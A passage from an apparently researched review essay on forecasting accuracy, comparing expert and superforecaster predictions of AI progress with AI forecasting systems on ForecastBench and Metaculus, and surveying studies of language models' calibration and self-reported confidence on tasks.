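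The two-year rule may also have lowered the panel's forecasts for 2030, which had a median of about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. The 5% forecasts for 2026 probably did not depend on the rule, because anyone who applied it would have said almost zero.

Mayland's account also shows how a skilled forecaster looks for a reference class when there isn't a good one. He noted that the problems were on average about a century old and that only one had been solved. That record is some evidence about human mathematicians but little about a new kind of solver. He also considered benchmark results but said he didn't know how relevant they were. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide whether to believe an executive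 with a product to promote. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, although another company solved the problem.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research, and far surpass people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had worked on the scenario, compared its figures with what had happened. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes predicted to take a year were taking about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

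Lifland and Kokotajlo's main grade is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The errors varied by measure. The scenario predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

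Strictly speaking, a scenario can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because it is only one path among many. Todd notes that this one showed the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Being a third too slow or too fast over a year is still a small error compared with the typical AI researcher's forecast about the Millennium Problems, which was off by decades.

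*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more serious criticism of optimistic forecasts. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Naam compared extrapolations of these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times either company's figure.

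The extrapolation for September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so both companies' figures were about 10 minutes. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. Some of the tasks employees give to AI may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the companies' figures too low, but this effect would have to be very large to explain the gap.

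Todd's and Naam's findings are compatible. Forecasters expected AI to do worse on METR's tasks than it did, while people who extrapolated from the results expected too much of AI in ordinary work. An overseer could underestimate next year's test scores and still overestimate what the model can do for its users. They could also underestimate what it can do if the task that matters is a tidy one, such as finding a flaw in software.

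### COVID-19 and American democracy

The COVID-19 pandemic also surprised experts. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Participants estimated four figures about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

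A calibrated forecaster would expect three of their four ranges to contain the answer, but the experts averaged 1.8. They were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even when compared only with those who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they underestimated how large the pandemic would become, and because all four figures depended on its size, that one mistake could make several answers wrong.

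Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys experts about the health of democracy in the United States. Its experts have tended to be too pessimistic, so it publishes forecasts adjusted to try to correct for this, as well as the original medians. If events that experts put at 30% in past surveys happened 15% of the time, a simple correction would be to report 15% whenever the experts say 30%. Dawid recommended this kind of adjustment.

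Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares the original and adjusted expert forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting systems. Experts answered questions about only six main events, and the comparison isn't a fair test because the forecasts weren't all made on the same day. One AI system answered on June 16, while the Metaculus figures are from August 11, so the Metaculus forecasters had eight more weeks of news.

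The correction assumes that the experts' next mistake will be like their earlier ones. If experts have overestimated threats to elections for years and the threats then become real, halving their probabilities would weaken a correct warning. A similar upward correction to AI forecasts would have improved the forecasts for Cybench, which were too low, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified, which were already too high.

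### One bias or a few shared surprises

Forecasters missed many AI questions in the same direction, which could mean that they were badly calibrated or that a few surprises each affected many questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. But much the same improvement in language models drove all four. If the last of these, olympiad gold, could happen only if the other three did too, the chance of all four was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

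With a correlation of 0.8 between the outcomes, Kish's formula gives 4 / (1 + 0.8 × 3) ≈ 1.2, so the four misses are only slightly stronger evidence than a single miss. For the experts, the chance of all four misses lies somewhere between 1 in 500 and 8.6%, which is low enough to be concerning, though bad luck could still explain them.

Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how one judgement can affect many forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, so he often forecast results about halfway between the two. If the slow trend would lead to a score of 20% and the fast one to 60%, the halfway forecast is 40%, which is reasonable for someone who can't tell which trend will hold. But if the fast trend continues, halfway forecasts will be too low on every benchmark, and counting ten benchmarks as ten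 separate errors would exaggerate how badly the forecaster had judged.

This can't excuse the whole record, however. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 could have learned from it, and by August 2025 the faster trend had lasted more than a year, yet the panel's forecasts were still too low. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although he adds that some experts don't agree there is a problem. For benchmark scores and mathematics, a persistent bias now seems a better explanation than bad luck.

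Forecasters don't necessarily underestimate novelty in general. They were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, for example. Judging them only on the unlikely things that AI has done also repeats the forecaster's dilemma, because it leaves out the unlikely things that AI hasn't done. If forecasters had given a 5% chance to each of 20 different AI breakthroughs and one had happened, they would have been calibrated. To test whether they underestimate such breakthroughs, an examiner would need to score every forecast of an unprecedented AI event, including those that resolved "no", and count breakthroughs with a common cause as a single event.

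### When extrapolation beats judgement

Extrapolating a trend has been hard to beat when there were already several years of data. According to Epoch AI, people in the AI Digest survey who underestimated Cybench scores tended to argue that the tasks looked difficult instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. The apparent difficulty seems to have misled them. Some also expected companies not to publish high scores, because doing so would mean admitting that their models could be used for cyberattacks.

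A forecaster still has to decide which trend to continue, which is another form of the reference class problem. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds two points each time would expect 12% after 10%, which is eight points too low. A logarithmic trend can't continue to the top of a percentage scale, because doubling 60% gives 120%. The forecaster also has to judge when the trend will flatten, and some respondents expected this later than it happened on SWE-bench Verified.

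Forecasters also need judgement to decide whether a measured trend is relevant to the event they are forecasting. Naam's comparison suggests that METR's results were a poor guide to ordinary office work. Todd, by contrast, wrongly doubted that success on FrontierMath would carry over to unsolved problems. The benchmark scores alone could not have shown which results would carry over.

Extrapolation has worked much less well for society's reaction to AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI assistants. He wrongly expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralize control of its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but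 Chinese companies still compete with one another.

Nardo lists questions that can't be answered from a graph, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. AI forecasters will give a probability for almost any of them. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two such systems about a treaty between the two countries to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement has put money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had trusted the systems until they disagreed with him. There have been arms control treaties before, but none on AI, and we would need hundreds of similar questions to tell which figure is closer.

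## Live forecasting contests for language models

Since 2024, public contests have scored thousands of forecasts that language models made before anyone knew the outcome. The best systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people do, a big improvement in two years. But this is limited evidence of how well they forecast unprecedented events, because few of the questions concern such events, and on many of the others the forecasters could see a prediction market's forecast.

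### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses two kinds of question. A program writes "dataset questions" from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Each dataset question covers up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. "Market questions" come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. A new round starts every two weeks, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

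*ForecastBench* compared language models with 39 superforecasters, who answered a set of 200 questions in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecasts beat the best model (p < 0.001). The models did only about as well as the median member of the public, even when given news articles and forecasts from a human crowd.

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The p-value for the gap between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if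 the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, so luck could explain all four gaps. High p-values don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions can also produce them. The institute considers parity a better reading of the results than AI superiority, and warns that the results may change as more questions resolve.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters have not taken part since 2024 and the current systems answered different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty, which on market questions means subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, recalculated these scores from the benchmark's public data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is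 −0.017 (lower is better). Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.022.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to comparing constantly improving machines with a single human performance from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. The second objection seems more serious, because it means ForecastBench did not measure what superforecasters can do at their best. A human baseline may not age very quickly, since volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were no better calibrated in their third year than in their first. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

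### What seeing the market price is worth

On market questions, forecasters can see a good forecast, the market price, before making their own. ForecastBench records each market's price ten days before the forecasts are due and includes it with the question. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens is priced at 36 cents, that implies about a 36% chance of the event. The superforecasters saw these prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

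To put the adjusted scores on a friendlier scale, the benchmark adds back the market's average Brier score, which was about 0.077 in August 2026, and then calculates

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Higher is better on this scale. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. Copying the price on the due date would give 100 × (1 − √0.077), or about 72.3. But forecasters see the price from ten days earlier, which has a Brier score 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives about 70.9.

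| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| Benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

*Scores in August 2026, from Dominus.*

ForecastBench runs its own fairly simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. The models did barely better without the price than they would have by always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged.

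Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The post describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news, so the count is somewhat harsh on the entries. A direct comparison of leaderboard scores is milder, with 204 of 273 entries (75%) scoring no better than the 70.9 for copying the market price.

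If one tests only Cassi and the superforecasters, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends testing only these two on the grounds that other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it ranked high on the same leaderboard.

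The original *ForecastBench* paper says that some models had the crowd's forecasts, which is consistent with this analysis. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed this advantage and reported that the best model without those forecasts was less accurate. But nobody has published the same comparison, with and without the price, for outside systems that have search tools, so we don't know how much of Cassi's score depends on the price. A fair test would also have to stop such a system from finding the price online.

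Some systems' forecasts stay very close to market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Two good forecasters with the same information should often agree, so this closeness doesn't prove copying.

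Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can add information that market prices lack. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied prices. Most of this evidence comes from tests on past events, where information about the outcome can leak in, although Alur and colleagues built a system to detect such leaks.

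A smaller test by the Financial Times, which Good Judgment describes, compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers. Before a cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. This is thin evidence for Good Judgment's claim that the superforecasters showed superior judgement. At 92%, the market's Brier score for that decision was only 0.0064, and a forecaster who always rounds 92% up to 100% will sometimes be badly wrong.

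Following a good market is sensible for most purposes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and a system that follows the crowd would share that bias.

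An overseer worried about a new kind of AI accident will usually have no market to consult, so the most relevant score is the one for forecasts made without a market price. The only such score available is 51.5, which probably underestimates today's best systems because they can search for evidence and combine several forecasts.

Comparing leaderboard scores from different months can also be misleading. In April 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although almost all of their forecasts and the outcomes were the same. The score dropped because the average market question in the pool had become harder, which changed the number that the benchmark adds back to scores.

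### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. They can discuss each question, and the bots can't see their forecasts. But the bots can search the internet, so they may still find a market price or another crowd's forecast.

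Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
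|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, such as 49% instead of 60%. A score of −0.26 means that they typically gave it 99.7% as much. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so there is no sign that either team was better.

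The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly matched the professionals by the next comparison. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the score difference ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals could still have had a small real advantage. They were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

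In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, and in summer four of them did. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In spring 2026, two people took the first two places over about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on August 20, including first. AI systems finished in the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). With so few questions, the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilful,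 so the comparison of teams is better evidence. Both the Cup results and the comparison of teams suggest that the best bots are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on this kind of question.

### Calibration apart from accuracy

The scores in these contests reward discrimination as well as calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured calibration separately with KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 of these questions about events in October and November 2025, given only each question and its rules.

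The models chose the right answer 64% to 69% of the time. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of answers that were "yes". Nel concludes that all the models were overconfident and that longer reasoning made calibration worse.

Part of this result probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt. GPT-5.2 had to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the answer was "yes". It answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event didn't happen, the scoring treated this as a 95% forecast that the event would happen, with a Brier score of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

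| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

Error was lowest for the model whose answers and probabilities agreed most, and highest for the model where they agreed least. The published errors are therefore weak evidence of which model was best calibrated.

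GPT-5.2 and Claude are still overconfident when one reads their numbers as confidence in the chosen answer. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. When it was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time. Claude was 74% confident on average and right 69% of the time, but when it was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 21% of the time. GPT-5.2's 15-point gap is large, though far smaller than the published error suggests. Comparing one model that reasons at length with other companies' models can't show that the reasoning caused the gap.

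Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked at how forecasting ability varies by subject. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 questions in each of six domains. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

| Domain | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
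| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

*Averages over the four models.*

With 25 questions per domain, one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. News did not consistently help, which is still surprising. One model correctly predicted that a US share index would not close above 6,050 on a given day, then reversed its forecast after reading excited headlines about record highs. In another case, reports that tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150% led a model to predict that they would pass that level by the end of June, although governments often take longer to act than the news suggests.

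A third error came from an ambiguous name. Without news, a model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. With news, it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and predicted that they would not. These examples were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how common each mistake is. But there are often rumours and unfamiliar names around new technologies too, and an AI system assessing one could easily make the same mistakes.

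The calibration figures in this study are unreliable for the same reason as Nel's. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34, so some of its "confidence" scores must have referred to something other than the chance of "yes". An overseer should check which outcome a model's stated confidence refers to before using it.

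### Models that hedge

Alur and colleagues found that models were underconfident, with forecasts that drifted towards 50%, for example giving 60% when the right figure is 85%. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings made the models cautious.

Their system has several agents research a question independently. A supervisor then looks for points on which the agents disagree, runs further searches to settle them and produces a single forecast. An earlier design, in which a model simply read all the forecasts and chose a final figure, was less accurate than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

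The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. It changes a probability p to a new probability p′ using

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where one chooses a and b to fit earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a is greater than 1, the correction makes forecasts more extreme. For example, with a = 2 and b = 0, it squares the odds. A forecast of 60% has odds of 3 to 2, which become 9 to 4, or 69%.

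The same correction would turn 10% into 1.2% and 1% into about 0.01%. Making a 1% risk look a hundred times smaller could be disastrous for an overseer. Engineers will rarely have enough outcomes to check the correction at such low probabilities, so they would have to assume that the model hedges as much about unprecedented accidents as about elections. Hedging because "unexpected things might happen" is a mistake on most contest questions, but it may be justified for a new technology.

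Nel's findings and those of Alur and colleagues can both be true because the two studies tested different systems. Nel's models had no access to news, while Alur and colleagues' agents could search without limit. No single correction therefore works for all language models. Metaculus found that bot builders disagree, even within one contest, about whether making forecasts more extreme helps.

### Conditional questions

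Overseers often need to compare, for example, the chance of a serious incident if a company releases a model now with the chance if it waits six months. Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to such conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed partly to misunderstand what a condition was. In November 2026, the institute's researchers expected steady improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. They hoped for results from a new test within a few months.

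Conditional questions are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict later events. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's government, and let both versions run.

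In one pilot test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions. Adding a condition that changed nothing barely affected the score. When the condition actually changed a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than answering 50% every time. The altered games may have been harder to predict, so the model's trouble with conditions may not explain the whole increase. Lee and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, with too little data for firm conclusions.

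The game is useful for studying unfamiliar situations more generally, because forecasters can't look up news or market prices for an invented world. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely could read the reports almost perfectly. But their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

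The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. In a related analysis, a model estimated the 10th percentile of each civilization's treasury, a value the true figure should fall below 10% of the time. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes fell below it. These questions came from only 11 simulated worlds, so one kind of collapse may account for many of the errors. A game that follows fixed rules is also in some ways more predictable than the real world. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that accuracy on public questions extends to unfamiliar ones.

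### How many of the questions are unprecedented

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that market questions matter because they often call for judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the institute's examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both events are one-off, but forecasters can consult years of data on goals and temperatures.

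Metaculus gives similar examples, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, the average price of petrol in April and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The least familiar is perhaps whether Anthropic would be a "designated supply chain risk" on May 1. Half of each ForecastBench round consists of dataset questions, almost all of which are about how an existing series will continue. The published examples suggest that only a few questions in every hundred concern unprecedented events, though they are not a random sample.

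Nobody appears to have scored those few questions separately. Metaculus reports results by question format, and Karkar and Chopra report them by subject. Dominus comes closest, sorting questions by market price. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. But an uncertain event can be ordinary, such as a football match between equal teams, and a new kind of accident may have a price of 1%. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any unprecedented disasters among them are mixed in with events that are merely unlikely.

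Questions with no close past cases would not be hard to separate from the rest. Several people who don't know the forecasts could mark them before each round closes. If 2% of the 250 market questions in each round qualified, 26 rounds a year would provide 130. That is enough to detect that events with a 10% forecast happen 30% of the time, provided that most of the questions are independent, but not enough to test forecasts of 1%. The systems should answer these questions without access to market prices.

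## Controlled tests of model confidence on unfamiliar questions

Experimenters can choose questions that are unfamiliar to a model but whose answers they know or can soon check, then compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Forecasting contests allow less control because they can only use questions that arise from current events, and few of those questions are unprecedented.

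Researchers have made questions unfamiliar in several ways. Some fit a measure of confidence on one collection of questions and then test it on questions from another source. Some write questions that combine two fields, so that knowing only one isn't enough. Others ask about things that nobody could know, such as a scientific instrument that doesn't exist, to see whether the model responds that it doesn't know. Most commonly, researchers ask a model before, during or after it attempts a task how likely it is to succeed.

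### Familiar questions as a baseline

Models can report useful confidence on familiar questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on the same 99 trivia questions. Claude was right 92% of the time and DeepSeek 91%, with expected calibration errors of 0.05 and 0.03. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (50% for guessing). Claude scored 94% and DeepSeek 96%, but these figures are rough because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers.

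When the researchers kept each answer fixed but reworded the request for the model's confidence without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4–9% of answers. Asking the trivia questions again was a poor check, because DeepSeek repeated the mistake in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight.

The answer key was also wrong or too strict in places. Four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's counted as errors until the researchers checked them by hand. When the key marks a confident right answer wrong, the model looks overconfident. These grading mistakes are harder to catch in unfamiliar subjects, where fewer people can check the key.

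### Predicting success at a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before each attempt. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better, although overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

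A second experiment tested whether experience would correct the overconfidence. Each model received nine work contracts one at a time and could still see the earlier contracts and their outcomes. It could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of completing each one. Accepting everything, declining everything or choosing at random would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

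Some models improved with experience, but none fully corrected its overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly zero profit. On the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was still above 50%.

The models that earned more had barely improved at telling which tasks they could do. They had some of this ability from the start but made little use of it while they were confident enough to accept most contracts. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were reasonable given their stated probabilities, so the losses came mainly from poor calibration. It was also about as easy as possible for the models to correct their confidence, because the success rate stayed at 50% and they learned the result of every contract they accepted. An overseer assessing a new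 kind of task won't have eight earlier results from that kind of task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. After one copy of a model worked on a task, other copies estimated the first copy's chance of success from part of the record of its work or from the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished code |
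|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, but for GPT and Claude it fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Halfway through, Claude's average prediction was only ten points too high, but its AUROC was 52%, so its confidence predicted which attempts would succeed barely better than chance.

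Copies that saw only the task, before any attempt, were slightly better at telling successes from failures than copies that reviewed the finished code. This held for all three models, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT, however, it lowered confidence in good and bad code by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction would have had a similar effect.

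Before any attempt, the three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Their agreement would have falsely reassured an overseer who asked models from three companies for independent opinions.

*Blind Spots (2026)* tests whether models become more overconfident as tasks get harder. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model in the comparison, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on an easier set of command-line tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

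This is mildly encouraging, because a correction fitted on the easier tasks would have left an error of only two or three points on the harder ones. But both sets contain the same general kind of work, so the result is better evidence about harder tasks than about unfamiliar ones. None of these tests covers the leading models of December 2026.

### Confidence partway through long tasks

Knowing early that an agent will fail could let people stop it before it wastes money or does damage. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in five models doing research tasks that needed many web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence distinguished success from failure with an average AUROC of 85%, but halfway through, neither it nor any measure based on the model's internal probabilities for its next words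 exceeded 60%.

An overseer who stopped every agent whose confidence was below 80% at the halfway point would have done only slightly better than one who stopped agents at random. About 68% of the agents below that threshold went on to fail, compared with 62% of all agents. Of the agents whose confidence was below 80% at the end of the task, 95% had failed, but this threshold caught only 46% of the failures.

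Li and colleagues think early confidence is uninformative because agents keep changing their search strategy. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, gave up and tried Nobel laureates, then combined the clues. Its early confidence was about a strategy it later dropped. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included such a change, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt.

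Confidence was almost unrelated to success just before an agent's last switch and moderately related a few steps later. This fits the explanation, but the agent also has more evidence by then, which could produce the same pattern. Command-line tasks provide more support, since agents switched less often there and the AUROC at the halfway point was between 66% and 78%.

At the end of research tasks, the agents' confidence discriminated well between successful and failed attempts, but it was still too high overall. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

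The final AUROC of 85% is also far better than the 51–58% that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished code. This may be because a research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, while the code reviewers could read the code but not run it. Like the code reviewers, someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented accident has less to check an answer against.

Part of an agent's apparent self-knowledge may be an ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure? (2026)* measures how well the confidence of small agents predicts failure on simulated household tasks, both across different tasks and across attempts at the same task. Before any calibration training, two agents' confidence in the first few steps had an AUROC of about 83% across different tasks. Across attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 61% for one agent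 and 46% for the other. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted which attempt would fail better than the agent's stated confidence did. An overseer watching a single attempt at a new task needs the agent's confidence to distinguish between attempts at the same task, which it did much less well.

### Confidence read from a model's activations

A model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) might hold better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from these activations the chance that the model's answer is right.

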